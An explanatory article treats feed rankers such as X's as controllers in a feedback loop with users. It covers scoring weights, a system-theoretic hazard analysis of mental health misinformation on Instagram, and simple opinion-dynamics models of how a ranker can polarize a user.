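# Recommender and Ranking Models as Controllers of User Behavior and Public Discourse

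## How a feed is ranked and what a control loop is

A recommender system is software that picks items for a person from a stock far larger than anyone could look through. The items can be posts on X or Facebook, videos on YouTube or TikTok, news stories, films, or products in a shop. The system's ranker decides which items a user sees and in what order. It consists of a predictive model and a scoring rule that turns the model's predictions into a sequence. Social networks began without a ranker. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan described how feeds changed over two decades. They first showed only posts from accounts a user subscribed to, then also posts those accounts shared, and now increasingly show posts an algorithm predicts the user will react to. Twitter, now X, relied almost purely on users sharing posts until 2016, when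 it introduced a ranked feed.

People who build rankers mostly treat them as predictors. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, trace this habit to the era of the Netflix Prize, a contest begun in 2006 that graded entrants on how accurately they predicted film ratings. Rankers do make predictions, but they also act on them immediately by showing people some posts and holding back others, and people's reactions then shape the next predictions. Control engineering, the discipline behind thermostats and autopilots, has names for the parts of such a system, and safety engineers have a method for working out how it can go wrong.

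### One post on its way through a feed

X offers the most detailed public view of a large feed because it has released much of its code, first in 2023 and several times since. However, in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that all 30 ranking weights in the repository X updated in 2025 had a default of zero, and the values in actual use were stored outside the code. X released the weights too in August 2026, according to a TechCrunch report carried by Slashdot in *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it published.

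Suppose someone posts an argument for closing a city street to cars, and a user who does not follow the author opens X's For You feed. According to the documentation for X's May 2026 release (X, 2026), the system first fetches the user's recent reactions and the list of accounts the user follows, then gathers candidate posts. One store supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. A separate search covers posts from everyone else, including the street post. In this search, one neural network converts the user's features and past reactions into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the posts whose numbers best match the user's become candidates. The street post is among them. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked authors or with muted words.

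The remaining candidates go to the predictive model, a transformer (the neural-network design behind language models) that X adapted from its own Grok-1 implementation. The model takes in the user's history of reactions and the candidate posts. For each post, it estimates the probability that the user will like it, reply to it, repost it, click on it, mute its author, or report it, among other actions. The model made fifteen such predictions per post in May. By August it made about sixty, including durations such as seconds of viewing, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one reader's AI-assisted walkthrough of the code. The design prevents candidates from influencing one another's predictions, so the street post gets the same probabilities whatever else is in the batch.

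A weighted sum then reduces the probabilities to one number:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight X assigns to that reaction. The weights are positive for likes and replies and negative for blocks, mutes and reports.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes how the August code adjusts the summed score. The code multiplies the score of a post from a stranger by 0.75. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5 percent of its score, a third keeps 43.75 percent, and later ones keep less, down to a floor of 25 percent. The code can also lift one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place. This is a form of exploration, which means showing some items that the ranker does not currently predict will do best. The system sorts the posts by final score, keeps the top 50 out of an initial few thousand, drops any that fail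 a last check for spam or violence, and displays 35.

As the user scrolls, the platform logs a like, eleven seconds of reading, and a reply to the street post. The system uses these records in two ways. They join the history that the model takes as input at a later request, so its predictions for this user change without retraining. They also become training data. De Pasquale and colleagues describe the standard practice, in which a platform fits its scoring function to logged interactions from many users, and those interactions are reactions to items that an earlier version of the system selected.

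Other companies are also bringing language models and generative models into their feeds. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, telling investors that Meta was working to merge language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram, Threads and its advertising. *X-Rec Technical Report* (2026) describes a candidate source, built on a generative model, that engineers have launched on TikTok. They judged it by the familiar measure of engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, viewing time and likes. In A/B tests, which compare users who get a change with users who do not, engagement rose by about 4.1 percent for the category of content the source was built to supply, and by 0.011 percent overall.

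Narayanan gives a practical reason why companies have ranked feeds by engagement. A company may care about revenue, or about whether people are glad they came, but it has no good way to connect either to the choice of one post for one person at one moment. Engagement is easier to connect to that choice because a reaction arrives within seconds for every post shown.

### What a weight does

Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish the ranker's forecast of how a user would react from the platform's judgment of how much each reaction is worth. They also report a case in which a platform changed that judgment. In its 2023 code, it gave a reply a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, but in August 2026 the weight of a reply was only 5.0.

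A small example shows how much the reply weight can affect ranking. It compares the street post with a photograph of a harbor at dawn. Both are by strangers to the user, so the later discount applies to them equally. The probabilities are invented. The weights for likes and reposts stay at their 2023 values, and only the reply weight changes.

| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
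| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Street argument | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.575 | 0.235 |
| Harbor photograph | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.470 | 0.300 |

The first score, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.05 + 1.0 × 0.01 + 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.575. The argument ranks above the photograph under the old reply weight but below it under the new one, and the order flips at a weight of 8.25. Both columns use the same predictions, so X could not decide which order to prefer by testing how accurate the predictions are.

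Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this particular viewer will do something, not a count of what other people have done. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* makes this point to correct a claim that spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes because the report weight is −234 and the like weight is 0.5. Reports are also very rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. Even so, a small predicted chance of a report can remove almost all of a post's score. If the model gave the user one chance in a thousand of reporting the street post, that would take 0.234 off its score of 0.235.

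The weights also change over time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the releases, an X user named Mick tracked the weight on "not interested" from −43.2 in August 2026 through four changes to −55.72 in early December. By then the weight on a like was 0.708.

### From the thermostat to the feed

A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by comparing a temperature reading with that target, turning the heating on or off, and then taking another reading. The terms for the parts of this loop come from control theory, and *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) defines them for AI systems. A controller is an algorithm, a person or an organization that acts to control something, called the controlled process. Its actions on the process are control actions, and the information it gets back is feedback. The controller also needs a process model, an internal picture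 of the process on which it bases its decisions. A thermostat's process model contains only the latest reading and the designer's assumption that heating makes the room warmer.

| Term | Thermostat | Feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller | The thermostat | The ranker |
| Controlled process | The room | A user, a network of users, or the circulation of content |
| Control action | Turning the heating on or off | Showing, promoting, demoting or withholding an item |
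| Feedback | The temperature reading | Mostly engagement |
| Process model | The latest reading and the assumption about heating | Predictions of what each user will do |

Both are closed loops: the controller's actions change the feedback that guides its next actions.

A ranker differs from a thermostat in three ways. First, a thermostat corrects departures from a target temperature, while a ranker has no target and simply picks the items with the highest scores. De Pasquale and colleagues find several loops in recommender systems that are instead self-reinforcing, where a small early lead in attention brings more exposure and so a bigger lead. Second, a thermometer measures what the householder cares about, while engagement is only a proxy for what a platform or its users might want. Third, a ranker acts on people, who have plans of their own and some of whom study the ranker.

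A ranker fits the definition of a controller, although there is some merit to the objection that nobody designed it to steer anyone. The definition requires only actions that influence a process and feedback from that process. It does not require foresight, which a thermostat also lacks. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that engineers have not traditionally designed recommenders as control systems, and that methods for optimizing a sequence of recommendations toward a long-term result remain largely experimental. A typical ranker scores the posts for one request and stops there.

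A controlled process may also be a controller itself, so controllers can be layered. The staff at X who changed the "not interested" weight four times in four months were acting on the ranker. Managers act on those staff, and regulators act on the company.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

Safety engineers adopted this vocabulary because component failure could not explain some accidents. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give the example of the Mars Polar Lander in their handbook on hazard analysis. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as the craft touched the ground, and it relied on sensitive sensors in the legs to detect the landing. Unfolding the legs produced false signals in those sensors. Engineers could have expected this, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software registered a landing and cut the engines while the craft was still 40 meters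 up. The sensors and the software both worked as designed, but the software's process model was wrong.

Nancy Leveson's accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), generalizes from such cases. In STAMP, safety is a control problem, and accidents happen when the controls on a system fail to keep its behavior within safe limits. This can happen because parts break or because working parts interact badly, and the parts include people, organizations and regulators.

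STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis method built on that model. A thermostat in a house with old pipes can illustrate its four steps.

1. **Purpose.** The analysts decide which losses they want to prevent and which states of the system, the hazards, could lead to them. The loss here is burst pipes, and the hazard is a house below freezing.
2. **Control structure.** They draw the controllers, the processes, and the actions and feedback that run between them.
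3. **Unsafe control actions.** For each action they ask in what circumstances giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or prolonging it would lead to a hazard. Leaving the heating off while the pipes approach freezing is one.
4. **Loss scenarios.** They work out how that could come about. Perhaps the thermometer hangs in a sunny window, and the thermostat's reading is fifteen degrees too high.

Rismani and colleagues tried the method on three AI systems, including a model that predicts sepsis in premature infants, and found that its steps applied to them with few changes.

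Older methods of hazard analysis examine each part separately and then add up the results. Leveson and Thomas list what has to hold for this to work, including that a part behaves the same on its own as it does in its place, and that no feedback loops run through it. A weather model comes close to meeting those conditions. A forecast of rain does nothing to the clouds, and anyone can grade it the next day against a sky it did not touch. (Some forecasts are different; a widely believed prediction of a bank run can start one.)

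De Pasquale and colleagues write the case of the feed as a pair of equations, here in simplified notation:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, rₜ)

yₜ = g(xₜ, rₜ)

The user's state at time t, meaning interests, opinions and mood, is x. The recommendations are r, and the user's reactions are y. One equation describes how x changes over time, and a second describes how y is produced. A weather forecast doesn't affect the weather, so equations for tomorrow's weather need no term like r. In a feed, r belongs in the second equation because users can't reply to a post they never see. How strongly r also affects x, including what people come to think and want, has to be measured.

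## The ranker in a safety control structure

An analyst who treats a ranker as a controller has to decide what it controls, what harm could follow, and who else acts on the same process. Zanon Brenck (2025) made those decisions for one feed and one kind of content in *Mitigating Mental Health Misinformation on Instagram*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology and one of the few published hazard analyses of a feed. The thesis bases its description of Instagram on published research rather than on the company's code or staff, and adds interviews with ten young Brazilians.

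### A hazard analysis of Instagram

Zanon Brenck limited the analysis to three groups of controllers: users, Instagram's algorithms, and the company's developers and moderators. For each group, she specified a goal, a way to act, a model of the process and a way to observe it. The algorithms' goal is engagement, subject to further requirements such as safety. They act by recommending and moderating posts, and their model comes from training on past data. Users come for knowledge, support and a chance to speak, and they build their mental models partly from the posts they read.

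In Zanon Brenck's diagram, the controlled process is the flow and visibility of misinformation about mental health. A new post first goes through a moderation algorithm, which can filter it out. If it passes, the ranker selects which users to recommend it to. Developers and moderators act on these algorithms, and Instagram's management sets the targets.

She chose a single loss to study in depth: a decline in users' mental well-being from repeated exposure to misleading or distressing mental health content. Three hazards could lead to this loss. Each has a constraint, a rule the system must follow to avoid the hazard.

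| Hazard | Constraint |
| --- | --- |
| H-1: People act on unverified mental health information without consulting a professional | When people diagnose or treat themselves, the system must give them corrective information and guidance |
| H-2: The ranker favors high-engagement content whether or not it is accurate | The ranker must not promote content unless reliable health sources have verified it |
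| H-3: Financial incentives undermine moderation, so harmful misinformation stays online | The moderation system must detect and suppress harmful misinformation within a set time |

H-2 is based largely on a 2021 study by Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador, which found that recommenders biased toward popular items amplify misinformation over time. Zanon Brenck did not measure Instagram's ranker herself. H-3 mixes a hazard, that harmful posts stay up, with money, which is only one possible cause.

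She then listed seven control actions, from issuing moderation guidelines to reporting a post, and considered four ways each could be unsafe. This produced 28 unsafe control actions, and she analyzed two of them further. In UCA-6, the algorithm is configured to prioritize content, including misinformation, by engagement. In UCA-13, the filter does not remove harmful misinformation, so it stays in feeds.

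Zanon Brenck lists UCA-6 under the developers' action of setting the algorithm's design, although it sounds like a fault of the ranker. The ranker's own actions appear under "provide content" and include pushing misinformation to users because it engages them (UCA-18) and continuing to suggest harmful content after users have reported it (UCA-20). To prevent UCA-6, Instagram would therefore have to change what its developers aim for or what they learn about the results, whereas preventing UCA-18 would require changing the ranker's scoring rule or the information it receives.

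*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes two standard classes of loss scenarios, those in which the controller issues an unsafe action and those in which it issues a sound action that is carried out improperly or never reaches the process. In Zanon Brenck's scenario for UCA-6, the ranker is designed on the assumption that high engagement indicates quality. A post promising a cure for anxiety gets high engagement, and the ranker cannot distinguish it from good advice.

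In her scenario for UCA-13, posts get past the filter by using euphemisms and emojis that its keyword models do not recognize. She classes this as a failure of execution, but it looks more like the filter never issued the command to remove the posts, because it had classified them as harmless. If so, the filter needs better information about posts rather than a more reliable way of removing them.

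### What ten interviews changed

Zanon Brenck asked the participants, aged 20 to 33, about two invented characters. Ana comes across the claim that fasting cures anxiety. Gabriel decides from posts he has seen that he has ADHD (attention deficit hyperactivity disorder) and changes his habits accordingly.

The original H-2 described a ranker that favors whatever is popular. Participants were more worried about a feed that narrows around one person. One man said his feed had grown darker over several years, until friends asked him to stop forwarding posts from it. Zanon Brenck rewrote H-2 to describe a ranker that reinforces personalized echo chambers and so increases exposure to misleading content. She also replaced the verification rule with a constraint that the ranker must periodically introduce contrasting or diverse content.

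To do this, another participant suggested that for every five Reels (Instagram's short videos) someone watches, one should come from an organization with expertise in the subject. Zanon Brenck turned the idea into an "echo chamber breaker," a separate algorithm that checks a user's feed for repetition and instructs the ranker to insert posts from verified health institutions. She also recommends trigger warnings on mental health content, verified status for health institutions, and a filter that lets users limit their feeds to validated health content.

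The interviews are decent evidence of what these ten people noticed and feared, but they can't establish what the ranker did. It may have drawn the man with the dark feed toward darker posts, or it may have followed a change in his mood, and his story would sound the same either way. The sample was also narrow. Nine of the ten had a degree or were studying for one, and Zanon Brenck recruited participants through her own contacts and theirs. Moderation, the subject of UCA-13, hardly came up.

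### One video, four unsafe actions

A control action is unsafe only in a particular context, so a hazard analysis can't sort posts into safe and unsafe ones. Accurate posts show this most clearly. Suppose a psychologist posts a video explaining that stress and lack of sleep can cause the same forgetfulness as ADHD. The control action is to promote this video to a given viewer. The viewers below are invented, although one participant described a friend who was sure he had ADHD and was furious to learn from a psychologist that the cause was stress.

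| Control action | Context that makes it unsafe | Possible result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promoting the video | Ana's sister has ADHD and is waiting for an assessment | She decides she is only tired and cancels the appointment |
| Failing to promote it | Gabriel has watched forty videos this week about diagnosing oneself with ADHD | He starts treating himself without seeing anyone |
| Promoting it too late | Gabriel has already bought stimulants from a friend | The video arrives after the decision it might have changed |
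| Promoting it for too long | A teacher has seen a doctor and is recovering from burnout | Her feed keeps returning her to the subject of stress |

Showing the video more widely would help Gabriel but would also reach more people in the position of Ana's sister. To serve both, the ranker would need information about viewers' health that it does not have and that many viewers would not want it to collect.

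The case in which promoting content does harm is easy to overlook. In Zanon Brenck's revised analysis, the control action is introducing diverse content, and her example of doing so unsafely is introducing content too similar to what came before, which is a failure to introduce diverse content. A better entry would describe harm caused by diverse content, such as showing a contrasting opinion on dieting to someone recovering from an eating disorder.

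In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems*, Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues (2023) changed the last of the four questions. They asked whether the controller gives too much or too little of an action, rather than whether the action goes on too long or stops too soon. Their version suits a ranker well, since moving a post from fortieth place to third is a matter of degree.

How might the ranker come to withhold the video from Gabriel? One loss scenario runs as follows, again with invented numbers.

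1. Gabriel is worried, so he watches videos about ADHD to the end and replays some of them.
2. The platform logs the long viewing times, and the ranker's predictions for similar videos rise.
3. The psychologist's video appears once. Gabriel does not want to hear its message and swipes it away after two seconds.
4. The ranker now predicts that he would watch a video like it for 4 seconds, and another video about self-diagnosis for 50.
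5. It sorts by score, and the psychologist's video falls below the last post displayed.
6. Gabriel sees nothing that contradicts his diagnosis and does not make an appointment.

The predictions in this story may be accurate, but the process model is faulty because it includes how long Gabriel will watch and omits whether he is becoming better informed or more anxious. The scoring rule then treats watching as a sign that a video is good for him. The software on the Mars Polar Lander made a comparable mistake when it treated a false signal, caused by the legs unfolding, as proof of a landing. Training the ranker to predict viewing time more precisely would make it withhold the psychologist's video more reliably.

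### One user, the network or the circulation of content

Zanon Brenck could have chosen a different controlled process. An analyst of a feed can treat one user, the network of users, or the circulation of content as the controlled process, and will notice some hazards and miss others depending on that choice.

Her choice, circulation, is practical because a platform can measure it by counting how often it displays each post. It also covers the people who make the posts. One participant, a physician, said her social media advisers had talked her out of mentioning where she graduated, on the grounds that credentials do not increase reach. An analyst of circulation can treat the physician's omission as an effect of the ranker, which an analyst looking only at one reader would have no reason to investigate.

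However, a count of views does not distinguish a thousand people who each saw a distressing video once from ten people who each saw it a hundred times. This distinction matters most to Zanon Brenck's loss, which comes from *repeated* exposure, but her controlled process blurs it. The interviews worsened the mismatch by moving H-2 toward personalized echo chambers, while she kept the system's original boundaries.

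If the controlled process is one user, the analyst follows that person's beliefs, mood and habits. The analyst can then identify a feed narrowing onto a single worry as a hazard, and a natural constraint is to limit how much of the feed one topic may fill. But the analyst misses small effects on many people. If a false claim about a medicine raised each reader's chance of stopping treatment by one in ten thousand, no individual's history would show it, but among ten million readers about a thousand more would stop. The analyst also misses whatever the user passes on to others.

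When the analyst treats the network as the controlled process, they track who hears from whom and how opinions spread through the population. At this level, it is a hazard if two groups stop hearing from each other, even if no member of either group seems to have changed. This approach can miss details about individuals and posts. Average mood across a network can hold steady while a few people's feeds become very bleak, and network models often reduce each person to one or two numbers and leave out whether a post is true.

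Jatho and colleagues warn that a team can struggle to find the right level of controller and controlled process if it does not limit the problem carefully. Rather than choose one boundary, Rismani and colleagues set three for each of their three AI systems and drew nine diagrams. They used the experience to write PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for people with no training in system safety. An analyst of a feed could likewise draw one diagram for each process, but would then have a much longer list of hazards to work through.

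### Sensor, controller or controlled process

Analysts can also choose where to place the ranker in the diagram. The sepsis model that Rismani and colleagues studied works as a sensor for a human controller, alerting a clinician who decides what to do. This arrangement is also common in government. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) considers caseworkers who use an algorithm to support their decisions, and treats its opacity as a hazard because a caseworker, a citizen or an ombudsman may be unable to find out why a decision was made.

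A sensor can become a controller. Rismani and colleagues point out that if a hospital makes the sepsis alert mandatory, the alert constrains the physician. Jatho and colleagues found a subtler form of control when they studied the risk scores for prescription drug misuse that doctors and pharmacists in many US states consult before supplying certain drugs. The doctor still decides what to prescribe, but the scores of all the doctor's patients together form a profile of the doctor, who may refuse effective treatment to protect that profile.

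The same study found that the programs were meant to reduce addiction and overdoses, but the score targeted drug diversion, the illegal supply or misuse of prescription drugs. As the programs spread, diversion fell but overdose deaths rose. This does not prove that the scores caused any deaths, but according to the study they could, because patients whom doctors turn away may look for more dangerous drugs.

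A ranker would be a sensor if a newspaper's editors looked at its predictions and then laid out the front page themselves. In an automatic feed, no person reviews the ranker's scores before users see the results. The closest case that Rismani and colleagues study is an insulin system, in which a reinforcement learning agent (a program that learns which actions earn a reward) sets a diabetic patient's doses without human approval. They treat the agent as a controller, with a map of its environment as the process model and a reward model as the control algorithm, the part that chooses the action. The insulin system has a great advantage over a feed because blood glucose is close to what the patient cares about and doctors broadly agree on a safe range.

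Alternatively, the ranker can be modeled as the process that its engineers control. Jatho and colleagues modeled a facial recognition algorithm used by police this way. They put it at the bottom of the diagram, below one group of controllers that develops it and another that uses it, and found 21 hazards and 32 unsafe control actions. Decisions made during development count as control actions here. An example of an unsafe one is failing to define social and ethical measures of success.

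UCA-6 treats Instagram's ranker the same way. This placement is natural for assigning responsibility because it leads to the people who can change a weight. It is less useful for studying what happens between changes, when the ranker composes millions of feeds that no engineer looks at. Engineers' control is also limited, since, as Rismani and colleagues note, developers choose a model's architecture and training data but do not control what it learns, and sometimes do not understand it.

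A ranker can be both a controller and a controlled process, as in Zanon Brenck's diagram, where it acts on the flow of content and developers act on the ranker. Calling it a sensor is harder to defend unless a person chooses the posts after seeing the scores.

### Prediction, targets and users who steer

A predictive model becomes part of a controller once a company uses its predictions to choose posts. If the company runs a new model beside the old one and only logs its predictions, the new model controls nothing. An engineer might object that a ranker only predicts, and that a controller needs a target. The first point is true of the predictive model by itself.

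Control engineers commonly use the gap between a target and a reading, but a ranker has no target, so a feed has no direct counterpart to that gap. STPA doesn't depend on it, because the analyst supplies the constraint and asks whether the controller's actions could break it. Constraints are arguably more important for a controller without a target, since a ranker that maximizes engagement has no level at which it would stop promoting a kind of post that raises engagement.

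Users are controllers too, and Zanon Brenck includes them among hers. They like, hide, report and unfollow, and the ranker responds. This is only weak support for another objection, that a feed is largely the user's own doing, because users can't react to posts the ranker withholds and have little say in how it interprets their reactions to the rest. Gabriel, for example, watched some videos about ADHD because he was frightened, but he never asked for more.

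The four unsafe control actions that Zanon Brenck lists for users' reactions reflect this imbalance, because they all concern what the system does with the reactions, such as letting old ones shape the feed long after a user's preferences have changed. Her evidence on how well users can steer the feed is thin. One participant who tried to avoid posts that upset her says in a quoted passage that such posts eventually stop appearing, but Zanon Brenck writes in her summary that they come back.

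### Would the constraints work?

The original constraint on the ranker, that it must not promote content unless reliable health sources have verified it, would be very hard to apply. Taken literally, it covers every post on Instagram, including those unrelated to health. Even if it covered only posts about mental health, the platform would have to identify them. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day, 2 percent of them about mental health, and uses a classifier that is 95 percent accurate both on those posts and on all others. It would hold back 19,000 of the 20,000 mental health posts, along with 49,000 posts about other things. Checking all 68,000 at five minutes each would take about 700 people working eight-hour days.

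Many of the relevant posts also contain nothing that a health source could verify. Several participants valued posts about personal experience, and no institution can confirm that someone felt less alone after a diagnosis. Verifying user accounts instead of individual posts would take less work, but Zanon Brenck cites evidence that health professionals in Brazil sometimes spread false claims. Her list of unsafe control actions includes wrongly filtering accurate but alternative perspectives (UCA-14). A strict verification rule would tend to have much the same effect, because it would leave those perspectives unpromoted.

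A narrower rule might work, under which the platform would let followers see an unverified claim about treatment but not recommend it to anyone else. Reviewers would have fewer posts to check, and people could still speak to those who chose to follow them. However, an influencer with two million followers could still spread such a claim to all of them.

The constraint that replaced it has the opposite weakness of being too easy to satisfy. It does not define "periodically" or "diverse," and it no longer mentions accuracy. A feed that alternated between promoting fasting and promoting crystals as cures for anxiety would comply. The recommended echo chamber breaker avoids this problem by drawing only on verified institutions, which makes it stricter than the constraint it is supposed to carry out.

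More exposure to good sources may not be enough. Zanon Brenck acknowledges the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's distinction between epistemic bubbles, where other views are merely absent and hearing them can help, and echo chambers, where members have learned to distrust outsiders. In an echo chamber, a video from a health ministry may only confirm members' suspicions. Zanon Brenck credits the user-controlled filter with covering cases where the ranker fails to introduce diverse content, introduces it too late or stops too soon. But the filter works only if users turn it on, and people who distrust official sources are the least likely to do so.

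The other two constraints also have gaps. The system is supposed to offer corrective information when people diagnose themselves, but a feed gets no direct feedback about what they have concluded or ingested. The moderation system must act within a time limit, but Zanon Brenck does not propose one.

Adding a controller, as Zanon Brenck does with the echo chamber breaker, is a normal outcome of STPA. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) gives the example of an automated warning for pilots who judge distances unreliably, and calls for repeating the analysis with the new controller included. Zanon Brenck partly did this. She saw that the automatic breaker and the user's filter could conflict, and recommended that the user's choice take priority. But her design also adds a team that decides which health institutions to verify, and she lists no unsafe control actions for that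 team. An obvious one would be verifying an institution that later gives bad advice. She has not tested any of her four recommendations, and suggests A/B tests and long-term surveys as the next step.

### How little of this work exists

When Zanon Brenck searched for studies combining mental health misinformation, Instagram and system analysis, she found two in Google Scholar and none in PubMed. Such narrow terms would miss work on other platforms and harms, but the wider literature on STPA for AI is also mostly about subjects other than social media. Rismani and colleagues studied sepsis alerts, insulin and image generators. Jatho and colleagues studied drug scores and facial recognition, and named a social media moderation system built on a language model as a subject for future work. Among the 2026 papers, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* is about people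 losing control of AI systems, and *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* is about a public agency.

Companies may carry out such analyses without publishing them, but there is reason to doubt that many do. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 practitioners from six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, some of whom had experience with recommendation systems. The interviews suggested that STPA could give useful structure to that work but would be hard to fit into such a fast-moving industry. X changed its weight on "not interested" four times in about four months, and a team following STPA strictly would have had to revisit its loss scenarios each time.

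## The loop between one user and the ranker

De Pasquale and colleagues' pair of equations for a feed does not specify how recommendations change a user's opinions or how those opinions shape the user's reactions. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) specifies both for one person reading about one issue on a news site that learns from clicks. Its model belongs to opinion dynamics, a field in which researchers use equations to describe how content and other people change a person's opinions. The model is simple enough to solve by hand, and other researchers have since varied its assumptions, so a reader can check which assumptions each conclusion depends on.

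### The opinion, the click and the ranker

Suppose the issue is closing city streets to cars. The user's opinion o lies between −1 (firmly against) and 1 (firmly in favor), and each article takes a position p of either −1 or 1. After each recommendation, the opinion changes to

o(t+1) = αo(0) + βo(t) + γp(t)

The weights α, β and γ are nonnegative and sum to 1. They apply to the user's initial opinion, the user's current opinion and the article, respectively. A user with a large α keeps returning to their initial opinion, while a user with a large γ is easily influenced by the article.

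Rossi and colleagues defend this averaging rule by citing experiments in which people's opinions moved closer together after a discussion. But in this model, reading a headline moves the user's opinion whether or not they open the article, and reading a headline is not much like having a discussion.

The user clicks with probability

½ + ½·o·p

A neutral user therefore clicks on half of the articles on each side. A user at 0.6 clicks on 80 percent of articles in favor and 20 percent of those against.

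Decent evidence suggests that people give more attention to sources they agree with. Garimella and Smith (2021), in *Political Polarization in Online News Consumption*, examined the browsing histories of tens of thousands of people and found that people stayed substantially longer on news sources that matched their politics. The links between news sites did not fully explain the pattern. This supports the direction of the click rule but not its exact form, and time spent on a news site differs from clicks on headlines that a ranker picked.

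The ranker has no access to the user's opinion. It first shows one article from each side, in random order, then tracks the share of each side's articles that the user has clicked. With probability 1 − ε, it shows an article from the side with the higher share, and with probability ε, one from the other side, so ε sets the amount of exploration. If the shares are equal, it picks a side at random.

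Suppose a neutral user has α = γ = 0.1 and β = 0.8. The first article is in favor, the user happens to click, and the opinion moves to 0.1. The second is against, the user doesn't click, and the opinion moves to −0.02. The ranker now has one click out of one for articles in favor and none out of one for articles against. If the next three articles are all in favor, the opinion goes to 0.08, 0.17 and then 0.23, and the chance of a click on a sixth such article is 62 percent. The ranker acted on what amounted to a coin flip, since the user started with no preference, but by the sixth article the user does lean in favor.

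### Where the opinion settles

Suppose articles in favor have won, meaning that the ranker now consistently treats them as the better-clicked side. The average position of the articles shown is then (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε. In the long run the user's average opinion stops changing, so it must equal its own update:

o* = αo(0) + βo* + γ(1 − 2ε)

Moving βo* to the left gives (1 − β)o*, and 1 − β is the same as α + γ. Therefore

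o* = (αo(0) + γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

If articles against have won, the plus sign in the numerator becomes a minus. The long-run click rate comes from averaging the click rule over the two kinds of article, which gives ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)o* when articles in favor have won. For the neutral user, the results are:

| Chance of showing the losing side (ε) | Long-run opinion | Long-run click rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
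| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 0.50 (balanced content) | 0 | 0.50 |

More exploration keeps the user closer to neutral but reduces the platform's clicks. Rossi and colleagues derive an exact relation between the two effects. With these weights and a neutral user, the gain in click rate over balanced content equals the square of the shift in opinion. A platform that raised ε from 0.05 to 0.25 would reduce the shift by 44 percent but lose 69 percent of the extra clicks. Moving from there to balanced content would lose the remaining 31 percent.

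Balanced content can still change some users' opinions. With these weights, it would move a user who started at 0.6 to 0.3, because half of the articles argue against that user's view.

Rossi and colleagues also simulated the model, and the results closely matched the formula. In one run, a user who started at 0.30, with α = γ = 0.15, saw mostly articles in favor, and their opinion was often around 0.65. In another run with the same settings, the user saw mostly articles against. The formula gives long-run average opinions of 0.60 and −0.30 for the two cases, so the side this user ended up on depended on chance. In a third run, articles against led for a while before articles in favor overtook them, so an early lead doesn't always last.

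They repeated this 1,000 times for each of 21 starting opinions. In a large majority of runs, the user's average opinion was more extreme than the starting one, and the ranker collected more clicks from users with more extreme opinions. They also tried 116 combinations of weights. For a user who started at 0.33, articles in favor won in between half and all of the runs, depending on the weights.

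A strong enough starting opinion prevents a user from ending up on the opposite side. The threshold is (γ/α)(1 − 2ε), which is 0.9 when α = γ and ε = 0.05. A user who started at −0.5 could therefore end up at 0.2, mildly in favor of something they had opposed. The formula shows that this outcome can sustain itself, but not how often it would happen.

These numbers are not forecasts. With β = 0.8, the user's opinion moves halfway to its long-run value after about three articles, and hardly anyone changes their mind about traffic that quickly. The long-run value depends only on the ratio of α to γ, so dividing both by a thousand would leave it at 0.45 but raise the number of articles needed to move halfway from three to about 3,500. Seeing that many could take a week or several years, depending on how often the subject comes up in the feed.

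### Two users who start almost alike

De Pasquale and colleagues present a simpler model, in which opinions run from 0 to 1 and the user has no lasting attachment to the original one:

x(t+1) = (1 − α)x(t) + αr(t)

Here α is the influence of the content and r is its position. The ranker has access to each user's opinion and shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Two users who start at 0.48 and 0.52 have nearly the same opinion, but with α = 0.1 they are at 0.17 and 0.83 after ten recommendations, and they continue toward 0 and 1.

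The separation is robust, since the users in Rossi and colleagues' model also split into two groups. But the extreme end points come from leaving out users' attachment to their starting opinions, and the neat sorting comes from giving the ranker direct access to users' current opinions. Under Rossi and colleagues' click rule, a user at 0.52 on this scale would click on 52 percent of articles from one side and 48 percent from the other. A ranker that had to learn from those clicks would often pick the wrong side, and the user's opinion would tend to move toward it.

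To weaken the loop, De Pasquale and colleagues have the ranker choose content at random from the whole range with probability ε. When ε = 0.2, the content shown to a user on the upper side averages 0.9, so the user's opinion fluctuates around 0.9 instead of approaching 1. Randomizing one recommendation in five therefore brings only a modest improvement, although a random item can also change which side a user near the middle ends up on.

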